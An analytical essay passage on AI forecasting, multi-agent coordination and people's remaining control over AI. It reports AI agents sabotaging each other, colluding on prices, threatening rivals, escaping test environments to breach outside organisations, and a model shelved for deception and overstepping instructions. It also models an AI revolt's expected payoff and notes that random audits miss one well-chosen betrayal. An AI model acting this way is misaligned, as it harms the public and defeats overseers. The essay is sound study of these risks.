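Persuading a minister to sign a contract helps only someone who can predict what the contract will lead to. Yudkowsky and Soares define prediction as half of intelligence, and Bostrom lists strategising among the superpowers an AI could have. If a more capable mind could see further ahead in politics, as a chess program does in chess, it could prepare for a crisis before its rivals noticed one coming. The opposing claim is that wars and elections depend on so many accidents that, past a certain point, more thinking hardly improves forecasts.

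### How much of a forecast is luck

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the probability someone gave an event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose someone gives two candidates in separate races an 80% and a 30% chance of winning, and both win. The forecasts score $(0.8-1)^2=0.04$ and $(0.3-1)^2=0.49$, an average of 0.265. Lower is better, and answering 50% both times would have scored 0.25, so the bad forecast outweighed the good one.

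The score also gives a precise meaning to *irreducible error*, the part that no forecaster can remove. If an event has a true chance $p$ and someone forecasts $f$, the score to expect is

$$p(1-p)+(f-p)^2$$

Only $(f-p)^2$, the squared difference between the forecast $f$ and the true chance $p$, depends on the forecaster. When the true chance is 70%, a perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.21, and someone who says 60% expects 0.22.

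Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, particularly teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, because they think such people already forecast nearly as accurately as the available data allows. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explain that the calculations behind a forecast are fairly simple, so a team of experts with modest software can already get nearly everything out of that data. But AI might do better by finding more data.

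A small difference in Brier score can also be worth a lot of money. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens and the market prices it at 60 cents, a trader who knows the true chance is 70% makes an average profit of about 17% on each purchase. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander recounts meeting a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on real events. The founder did not expect to repeat this, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money and people with similar AIs were starting to compete for the rest.

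Alexander usually disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, but he admits he has never found a decisive refutation of this prediction. If AI reaches the level of the best human forecasters and then stops improving, he writes, they may be right about persuasion and research too. If it keeps improving, he expects it to pass people in other skills. He thinks it should be clear within two years which of these is happening.

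### Parity on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI with superforecasters. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system searches for recent news, gives the question to several models, and uses another model to weigh their reasoning and choose a probability.

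Half the questions are dataset questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are market questions, taken from platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where people bet on or forecast events. AI matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In July, Cassi's system became the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute considers market questions a better test of judgement because many concern one-off events.

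*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) gives later scores for both types combined, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Superforecasters score 68.9, the best AI 68.8, ordinary people 62.8, and general-purpose models with no special tuning a little over 61. Even the best forecasters therefore score closer to 50 than to 100, though nobody knows how much of the remaining error can be eliminated.

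The institute acknowledges a serious weakness in the comparison, which is that AI systems are now answering different questions from those the superforecasters answered in July 2024. It adjusts for difficulty but warns that the adjustment grows less reliable over time. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, Dominus (2026) found that the superforecasters' published score on market questions fell by 4.7 points in four months of 2026, although none of their forecasts had changed. The score fell because newer questions were harder, which shifted the scale.

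The uncertainty ranges also overlap. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. The institute therefore says its results fit parity better than an AI lead. The results also can't rule out a modest human lead, since only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had an answer by August. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, and Harford wrote in mid-October that the institute was still gathering human forecasts.

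Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the result. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams, which earlier experiments found more accurate. It also says that some market questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, need little political judgement. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one forecaster adds that so many AI systems enter the contest that one will eventually beat the human score by luck.

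The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but the point about teams is important because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is mainly about teams. An AI that matches the median person working alone has not yet passed their test.

### Forecasting or copying the price

Good Judgment's most damaging objection is that the systems may be copying human forecasts. ForecastBench's prompts for market questions include the market price, and the institute had earlier found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus calculated what an entrant would score on market questions by submitting that price as its forecast.

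| Forecaster | Score on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The test models did barely better than answering 50% every time when their prompts left out the market price. When the prompts included the price, the models still did worse than if they had copied it. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was demonstrably more accurate after he corrected for running so many tests. This comparison is a little harsh because it uses a price ten days newer than the one in the prompts, but three-quarters of the systems on the leaderboard also failed to beat the older price.

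Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. Both beat it if one ignores the other 525 tests. Dominus considers this fair because other people had singled out these two in advance. Like Cassi's system, the superforecasters saw the market price, so the best AI may add about as much to it as they do. For most other systems, a high score on market questions reflects the knowledge of the people who set the price. A government that relied on such a system would still be relying on human forecasters.

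It is possible to forecast more accurately than the market. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares forecasts for 16 races, made the day before the US midterms. Superforecasters were more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.086 to Polymarket's 0.101. These scores assume that the Democrat won a race in Alaska that was still undecided, but the superforecasters would also have come out ahead if she lost. Sixteen races is a small sample, and the company did not test any AI, but elections are the sort of event that Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind.

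### Professionals against bots

Metaculus runs a contest that avoids most of Good Judgment's objections. Its human team is ten professional forecasters chosen for their track records. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analyses the spring 2026 round, in which the team had three days for each question and could discuss it. The team and the bots answered 99 of the same questions in the same months, and Metaculus hid the team's forecasts so that no bot could copy them.

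To compare the teams, Metaculus divides the probability the bots gave to what happened by the probability the professionals gave to it. It takes the natural logarithm of this ratio, multiplies by 100 and averages over the questions. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the whole series.

| Round | Score of the ten best bots against the professionals |
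|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. By summer 2026, the shortfall was about 0.3%. The professionals won both rounds in 2026, but by margins too small to distinguish from luck. Individual professionals still took nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer.

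This is the best available test of the prediction, which has held so far because AI has caught up with a trained human team without overtaking it. The bots would score about the same whether they had hit a limit that people had already reached or were passing the human level as they improved. The small improvement from spring to summer could be chance, so it doesn't show which is true.

In the summer round, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the best ten. Most of the extra bots were weaker forecasters, so this does not show how well many copies of the best bot could do. However, averaging the copies' answers would not remove the errors they share.

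AI's clearest advantage is again throughput. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from documents published by Ethiopia's election board. De Neufville had doubted AI because it lacks people's feel for how things tend to go, but he now thinks forecasters often substitute judgement for research they have no time to do. He adds that top human forecasters already use AI, so contests between people and bots partly compare two ways of using it.

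### Longer plans

Nearly all of these questions have answers within months. In a 2022 essay, the Harvard computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that AI's advantage would shrink over longer periods, because the real world is chaotic enough that extra intelligence adds little to long-range planning. In their view, AI would be much better than people at tasks with quick results, and people could use such systems as tools to defend themselves against an AI with long-term aims of its own.

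Chaos limits planning because small errors multiply. If an error in someone's picture of the present doubles every month, a picture a thousand times as accurate gives only about ten more months of useful foresight, since

$$\log_2 1000\approx 10$$

In a chaotic system, small errors keep doubling, so measuring the starting conditions a million times more accurately extends a forecast by only about twenty doubling times. Not everything in society is chaotic, and anyone can predict roughly how many 40-year-olds a country will have in twenty years. But the argument fits alliances, elections and wars well, and it is a strong reason to doubt that an AI could carry out an intricate plot that depended on dozens of people reacting as expected.

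The difficulty of long-range forecasting gives less protection against simpler plans. Someone who can't foresee the next decade can still collect money, computers and allies, which are useful in almost any future, and adjust along the way. Barak and Edelman concede that AI would be very good at the short steps. An organisation that made slightly better decisions than its rivals each month could be far ahead after ten years without a long-term plan.

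Forecasters have had particular trouble with AI itself. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that both the best people and the best AI systems underestimate its progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, he writes that they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem (a famous mathematics question such as the Riemann hypothesis) by the end of the year. Repeated errors in the same direction suggest that parity on ordinary questions may not extend to a world that is changing quickly.

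### Opponents who adapt

Planning also requires conditional forecasts, such as what will happen to unemployment if a finance minister raises taxes. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI was significantly worse at such questions. Experts he spoke to believe it still trails the top superforecasters on them.

Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead her. Governments often raise taxes when the economy is already in trouble, so higher unemployment may follow a tax rise that did not cause it. Researchers can't replay a real tax rise, so the institute studies this problem in Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which they can return to a saved position, change a single decision and compare the results.

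Opponents make planning even harder. In most events on ForecastBench, nobody involved cares what the entrants predicted, but a rival who discovers a plan will try to spoil it. Suppose a guard can watch only one of two gates each night, and an intruder must pick one to try. If the guard chooses by tossing a coin, even the cleverest intruder gets past only half the time. But real guards tend to follow routines, so an intruder who was good at spotting patterns would do better. Parity with superforecasters is some evidence that AI could learn such routines, but much weaker evidence about what happens after the guard notices and changes them, as the Kalshi trader's rivals did within months.

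Speed might matter more than foresight in a military contest. Alexander paid $8 for an AI forecast that drew on 212 sources and took five minutes, and a human superforecaster gave much the same answer. At that price, a general staff could test hundreds of possible moves every day and revise its plans after each enemy response. An enemy with the same system could do the same, so the side that acted on the advice faster would have the advantage.

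Power can also make up for poor foresight. For example, a government that can close a border does not need to predict who will cross it. Harford quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who points out that the only sure way to know where someone will be tomorrow is to force them to be there.

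## Coordination: whether AIs would act together

Karnofsky's argument about numbers assumes that hundreds of millions of AIs would work together. If half of them worked for one company and half for its rival, and both companies used some of their AIs to check the others, it would be a mistake to count them all as one force.

To become one side in a struggle with people, AIs would have to work together well and also want something that people oppose. A group can meet one of these conditions without the other. Hospital staff, for example, work together every day without trying to seize power, and many plots have failed because the people involved could not cooperate.

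### What copies have that human teams lack

Ngo uses the term *collective AGI* for a large group of AIs that are each generally intelligent and collaborate much as people do. In *AGIs as collectives*, he points out that they could communicate faster than human language allows, by sending each other data at any rate their designers allowed. They could also redesign their own rules for sharing information, which is much easier than redesigning a brain.

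A copy of an AI can pass all its memory of its work to another copy, because that memory is mostly text. An engineer who leaves a company, by contrast, takes most of what she knows with her.

But AI teams still have to communicate, and that gets harder as they grow. If any member might need to talk to any other, a team of $n$ has

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

possible pairs, which is 45 for ten members and 499,500 for a thousand. Companies deal with this by having people report to managers, and large AI teams mostly do the same. A single lead cuts a thousand agents' links to 999, but if the lead misunderstands the job, everyone may do the wrong work.

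Identical training can also be a handicap. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that started building a game together. Eighteen of them gave their working version of the code exactly the same name. When researchers asked each agent in another group to make something impressive, over half picked one of the same two kinds of program and ran into similar failures, although they could talk to each other. In one run, agents competing for a shared computer system sent it 2.4 million job requests, and it accepted 117. People would probably have tried a wider range of approaches. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all run on the same model.

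### Which tasks a team can share

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025), researchers at Google and their colleagues tested when a team of agents does better than a single agent. They ran 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave teams and single agents the same computing budget. The table compares the average scores of a single agent and a team in which one agent directed the others.

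| Task | Single agent | Team with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| Running a computer by typed commands | 34.4% | 27.8% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% |

Several agents can share the work of financial analysis. One can read the news while another reads company filings and a third studies operations, and the coordinator then combines their findings. But agents can't usefully divide the work of making an object in Minecraft. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and made the object. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory. This saved no time, and the team used much of its budget on messages.

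Across all the tasks and kinds of team, adding agents had close to zero effect on average. Teams used between 1.6 and 6.2 times as much text as a single agent to reach the same performance. Mistakes also spread. Kim and colleagues estimate that errors led to 17.2 times as much extra work in teams whose members never communicated, and 4.4 times as much in teams with a coordinator who checked the results. However, teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent did, so the larger figures mostly reflect wasted effort.

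*Language model teams as distributed systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that the structure of the task determines how much an AI team gains from extra members, following the same laws as in computer networks. A step that has to wait for another holds up an AI team just as it holds up a research project.

Kim and colleagues tested teams of at most four agents, using models that are now old. They found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent scored above about 45%, which suggests that teams might add less as models improve. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, saw this happen on hard tasks. They asked agents to build whole programs, either alone or with up to 20 helpers at once. On randomly chosen tasks, helpers raised the program's pass rate on hidden tests by only 1 to 5 percentage points,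 at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost.

On one hard task, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47% of the tests alone and 77% with helpers. But when Lyu and colleagues added one sentence telling the single agent to try out the original program before copying it, its score rose to 75%. The later GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88% alone, and helpers added just 2 points. Much of the team's advantage came from checking its work more thoroughly, which a single agent can also learn to do.

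Teams may still be worthwhile for very large jobs. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, gave 354 tasks to coding agents from three developers, with and without helpers. Among the longer tasks, teams scored 8.3 points lower than single agents on the set with the smallest programs and 4.3 points higher on the set with the largest. Teams took longer in 14 of 15 combinations of agent and task set, even though their members worked in parallel. In one run, the lead agent gave 20 helpers parts of a program to write and waited for all of them to finish. It ran out of time before combining the parts, and the program passed 92 of 440 tests.

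### Teams of hundreds

A plan to take power from humanity would be much bigger than any of these jobs. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how Cursor, which makes programming tools, ran large numbers of agents for weeks. At first, the agents had equal status and claimed tasks from a shared file. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting for each other. They also avoided difficult tasks. Cursor then divided the agents into planners, which created tasks, and workers, which carried them out. Hundreds of agents organised this way wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week.

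An even larger team worked on Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ for any whole number $n$ greater than 2. In September 2026, Anthropic published a version of the proof that a computer can check step by step. A researcher and dozens of agents had written it in 11 days, after early attempts in which the agents lost track of the project. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) report that a lead agent and 999 helpers then reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, using a third as much text and no direction from a researcher. The agents claimed tasks and left notes for each other in a shared database.

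Anthropic gave the team a head start by providing a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 results from the earlier proof, and the team also ran on a newer model. Even so, few human organisations could get a thousand new members working usefully within a day.

A proof suits a team unusually well because a computer can immediately check whether each piece is correct. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, also found large gains on a test that gives agents unfamiliar problems. A team that shared its findings solved as many problems as a group four times its size whose members worked separately. But separate agents sometimes did better when computing power was limited or progress was hard to measure.

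*Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Zou, 2026) reports that teams of AI agents that had learned to organise themselves averaged 66.7% on mathematics and physics problems. Their strongest member scored 48.8% alone, or 58.7% with as much computing power as the team. The teams gained most on problems where they could tell correct reasoning from incorrect.

Some of the apparent benefit of teamwork among AIs comes from doing more work. When 45 of Anthropic's agents shared a forum while searching software for security flaws, they found 266, compared with 21 for agents working separately. But the team also produced four times as much text and searched more of the code. In the parts that both searched, the team and the separate agents found about as many flaws for the same amount of text.

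Open-ended research is harder to check than a proof. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which 35 laboratories ran agents that published studies and reviewed each other's work. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 openly corrected mistakes in their own work before publishing it, without being required to. The agents reliably found errors when they could run the code, but they produced few new ideas.

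AIs plotting against people would get much less feedback than AIs working on a proof, because they could not test most of the plot in advance. They would also have to combine facts that only some of them knew. Anthropic tested this skill by asking groups of four agents to make a choice, such as which person to hire. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts that together pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups running the Mythos 5 model were right about 85% of the time, while groups running other models were right 17 to 36% of the time. Like many human committees, these lower-scoring groups relied on what everyone already knew. More capable models did better on this test, so the weakness may not last.

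### Copies that fight and rivals that collude

AIs can work well together, or even be identical, without sharing a goal. Anthropic put three copies of the same model on a shared system and told each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None of them initially knew about the others. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work.

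Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended with one copy locking the others out or with no settlement after four hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though in some of these one copy had first won by force. The copies had fought to carry out their instructions rather than to help each other. In many of the truces, they explained the conflict and asked a human to step in.

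Agents with competing interests can still cooperate at someone else's expense. In another of Anthropic's experiments, between three and eight agents sold the same goods, and each had to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. Each agent earned more by keeping prices high, so they needed no loyalty to each other to cooperate, and customers would have paid more as a result.

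Collusion can also break down. In a repeated *prisoner's dilemma*, a group does best if everyone cooperates, but each player gains by betraying the others. When Anthropic's agents played this game, they all adopted the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time, which reduced their total reward.

Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, describes a weaker kind of coordination. A thousand agents had to choose between two meaningless options, and they came to agree although they got no reward for it. Such conventions make cooperation easier, but agents can share a convention without sharing a goal, as drivers do when they keep to the same side of the road.

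Training also affects how readily AIs collude. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that Claude formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in a business simulation, and that this stopped when Anthropic removed the training it thought was responsible. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a lead agent made them more willing to defer to other agents. Anderson also describes real incidents in which agents from one developer coordinated in ways that nobody had authorised. He recommends monitoring a group of AIs with a different model, ideally from another developer, because whatever makes one copy of a model misbehave may do the same to a copy monitoring it.

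### Whether the totals decide

Karnofsky claims that the totals on each side matter most, but this applies only if AIs are willing to unite against people. In his post on Cold Takes, he compares AIs to rebels in a civil war, who mostly avoid hopeless attacks and wait until they can strike together. If he is right, years of peaceful competition between AIs would not prove that they would stay divided.

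According to Bales, whether AIs would cooperate to seize power depends partly on whether they can do the reasoning that cooperation requires. The examples of the Fermat team and the price-fixing agents suggest that they increasingly can. Cooperation also depends on whether AIs have better ways of cooperating with each other than with people. An AI might let a possible ally test a copy of it in thousands of invented situations, which no human negotiator can offer. But its developer can run the same tests and usually has better access to the model.

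Bales's other condition is whether people have anything to offer an AI alliance. The balance-of-power reply to Karnofsky depends on this. If several AI systems compete for power, people could side with some of them against others. Even AIs less capable than the attacker would reduce its advantage over people, and an AI that attacked and lost might be shut down, so trading with people could be safer for an AI than using force. This protects people as long as AIs need something from them, but protects them less if AIs can supply everything for themselves.

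None of the experiments tested whether AIs from rival developers would side with each other or with people. The fight over programming languages suggests that instructions can set even identical copies of an AI against each other, while the pricing game suggests that competitors can cooperate when they share an opportunity. Which result better predicts how AIs from rival developers would behave probably depends on what they stand to gain.

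Ngo expects a collective AGI to be less single-minded than one AI that could do as much intellectual work, because its members' goals may conflict. But he warns that competition between members could make the group dangerous. For example, competition between companies makes humans more dangerous to chimpanzees, although few companies want to harm them. AIs that never unite against people might still harm them while fighting each other.

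### Three developers and one public

Suppose three developers each have AIs that run 20% of the economy and armed forces, the public runs the other 40% itself, and the larger side wins any fight. Together, the AIs would have 60% and could defeat the public, as Karnofsky's totals imply. But if one developer's AIs sided with the public, that side would have 60%, so any one of the three groups of AIs could prevent a takeover.

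C's AIs therefore have to guess what the others will do. Say they think that A's AIs and B's AIs each have an 80% chance of going through with a revolt, independently of each other. They expect a third of everything if all three groups take part, and nothing if the revolt fails. The share they can expect from joining is

$$0.8^2\times\frac{1}{3}\approx 0.21$$

The AIs already run 20%, so a revolt is barely worth the risk, and a small concession from the public could make it not worth the risk. If A's and B's AIs were trained so similarly that they always made the same choice, the chance that both took part would rise from 64% to 80%, and the expected share would rise to 27%. The public is therefore safer if the developers' models differ.

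The calculation also assumes that A's and B's AIs would share the winnings. After a victory, they could turn on C's AIs with twice the resources. An AI with modest goals would probably prefer a secure 20%, but one that always wanted more might gamble. Much also depends on which promises each party could make credibly.

| Promise | Reason to believe it | Reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| A's AIs offer C's AIs an equal share after a takeover. | C's AIs could test copies of them first. | Nobody could enforce the deal afterwards. |
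| A's AIs offer human helpers good treatment after a takeover. | They need the helpers now. | They may not need them later. |
| The public offers C's AIs continued operation and some resources of their own. | It can write the offer into law. | AIs generally cannot own property, and a later government could repeal the law. |
| C's AIs offer to warn the public of any plot. | People can investigate each warning. | The AIs might report small plots and conceal a large one. |
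| Developer C offers the public inspections and a way to shut its AIs down. | The state can punish a company that breaks its word. | C may fall behind rivals that make no such offer. |

A secret pact between AIs is also weak because developers keep retraining and replacing their models. A's AIs cannot guarantee that next month's version will keep their promise, and C's AIs may be replaced before they can benefit from it. Governments face the same problem at elections, but courts and treaties can hold a new government to what the previous one agreed.

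C's AIs would most likely stay with C, since they follow its instructions and C can change them. The public might split more easily. If A's and B's AIs won over a group of people who ran 15% of the economy and armed forces, perhaps by promising them high office, that alliance would have 55% and could win without C's AIs. People would then be using AI to seize power, as Davidson fears, and AIs would be joining forces, as Karnofsky fears, in the same event.

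## Hardware, money and law: what people still control

Even the strongest alliance of AIs would start out on machines that people own. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, using printing machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Cloud companies own most of the big data centres, and utilities supply the electricity. To act independently, an AI would have to get hold of several things that people now control.

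| What the AI would need | Who controls it now | How firmly |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Chip makers, cloud companies and AI developers | Firmly in large data centres, less so on the small servers that thousands of firms rent out |
| Land and electricity for more data centres | Landowners, utilities and governments | Firmly before construction, less so once customers depend on the site |
| Money | Banks and account holders | Firmly in law, though a person can hold money on an AI's behalf |
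| Physical labour | Workers, employers and owners of robots | Very firmly today, less so if capable robots become common |
| Protection from shutdown | Whoever operates the hardware | Firmly, if the operator notices a problem and can manage without the AI |

People have the least control over models that developers publish for anyone to download. Once thousands of people have the file, nobody can switch off every copy. These models have usually been less capable than the best private ones, but they keep improving too.

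Since AI systems have no legal standing, a person or company has to hold property and sign contracts for them. Dean Ball of OpenAI argues that when an AI takes high-stakes actions that affect bystanders' safety or property, the law should ensure that others can trace those actions to a responsible person or an organisation that people control. He also wants people to be free to use AI anonymously in many settings, and admits that his principles are in some tension. Tracing an action to whoever is legally responsible doesn't always reveal who made the decision, for example when a general signs whatever an AI drafts.

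### Whether AIs could get out of reach

In his post on Cold Takes, Karnofsky accepts that if everyone could see that AIs were trying to defeat humanity, people could hinder them by attacking or shutting down the few places where most of the servers are. He therefore expects hostile AIs to secure some property first, with the help of human allies. Since it would officially belong to people, the authorities might not recognise the danger. It might eventually be so well defended that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. He also expects people to build AI into the whole economy anyway, possibly including robots and weapons.

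Karnofsky thinks a huge population of AIs could fit into a relatively small space. If each copy needs as much computation as he assumes, one H100 chip can run between one and six copies, so a million copies would need at least 170,000 chips. With cooling, those chips would draw around 170 megawatts, as much as a city, which any utility would notice. But GPT-5 needs far less computation than he assumed, and a million copies of an AI that efficient might fit into an ordinary data centre. How well AIs could hide therefore depends on how much computation human-level AI will need, which nobody knows.

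Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep control even of misaligned AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that this doesn't seem particularly hard and needs no scientific breakthroughs. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they propose limited permissions, audits, monitoring, fail-safes and circuit breakers. A fail-safe puts a system into a safe state when something goes wrong, and a circuit breaker halts it automatically, much as stock exchanges halt trading after a steep fall. All of these measures restrict what an AI can do, so in principle they work whatever its goals are. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the critic oliviahelens still considers technical progress on alignment urgent.

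Audits illustrate both the strength of this approach and its limits. Suppose auditors check a random 5% of an AI's decisions and recognise every bad one they see. If the AI makes 60 bad decisions, the chance that they catch at least one is

$$1-0.95^{60}\approx 0.95$$

If an AI makes only one bad decision, the chance that a random audit catches it is 5%. Random audits are therefore likely to expose habitual misconduct but unlikely to prevent a single, well-chosen act of betrayal, which is what Karnofsky fears. An organisation can check every decision of the most dangerous kinds, such as large payments or the use of weapons, but only if it knows in advance which kinds those are.

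### Agents that left their test environments

In summer 2026, AI agents from both leading American developers got into other organisations' computers. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and that Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations after reaching the internet during tests. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had escaped their test environment, while Anthropic had accidentally given its models internet access.

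Owning a computer therefore doesn't guarantee that an AI will stay off it. But getting into a system is much easier than keeping control of it once the owner finds out, so these incidents are better evidence that AI can escape confinement than that it could keep control of hardware.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the safeguards on the company's commercial products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. If so, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that known methods could have worked, but the company was not using all of them where it needed them. The incident also counts against their claim that the risks of AI arise from deploying it rather than developing it, because outsiders suffered while both companies were still testing their models.

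Human error will sometimes defeat even good controls. A laboratory that ran a thousand tests a day and set up one in ten thousand wrongly would make a mistake every ten days on average. Most of these mistakes would do no harm, but the laboratory would need a second safeguard against the rest.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described several such defences, starting with isolated research environments. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026), OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically. For research runs, OpenAI can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

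Thirty-five seconds is quick, but an AI thinking fifty times as fast as a person could do about half an hour's thinking in that time. The 35 seconds also start only when someone gives the order, so the time people take to notice a problem may matter more.

### What voters, regulators and a company have stopped

People have shown they can refuse AI the land it needs. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). In Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000, residents also removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported a $1 billion data centre for Meta. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives and that 77% of voters rejected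 data centre development.

State governments have even more influence. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott told the environmental regulator in September to halt permits for data centres. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated him in November, campaigned for a moratorium until the state passes laws on issues like water and electricity. Texas also exempts data centres from sales tax. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) puts the projected value of that exemption at $3.3 billion. The state could slow construction simply by ending it.

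But most of the anger was about electricity bills and pollution, so it might fade if developers paid for their own power stations. The measures also apply mainly to new sites in particular places. Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned American capacity, which leaves more than half in other states, plus everything abroad. Blocking new data centres slows the growth in the number of AI copies but does not switch off those already running.

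Regulators can act against a model directly. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A large company might find a fine cheaper than good safeguards, so losing market access is probably the stronger threat.

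The summer's breaches were the Commission's first serious test. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information because it judged that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". By 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, although its spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

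The EU's AI Act exempts research, and lawyers dispute whether the Act covers incidents during tests. If it doesn't, European regulators may have the least control over the most advanced models, because developers use those internally before selling them.

Companies can also choose not to release their own models. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that in September OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not quite meet the company's safety standard. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was highly deceptive and went beyond its instructions without checking back. OpenAI gave up a finished product, which is evidence that people are still in charge there. But customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra, so the cancellation didn't interrupt anyone's work. Withdrawing a model that hospitals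 and banks already relied on would be much harder.

### Being able to stop and being willing to

The more an organisation depends on an AI, the surer its managers have to be of a danger before they switch it off. Let $C$ be the cost of a shutdown, $L$ the loss if a dangerous system keeps running, and $p$ the chance that the system is in fact dangerous. A shutdown is worthwhile if

$$pL>C,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{C}{L}$$

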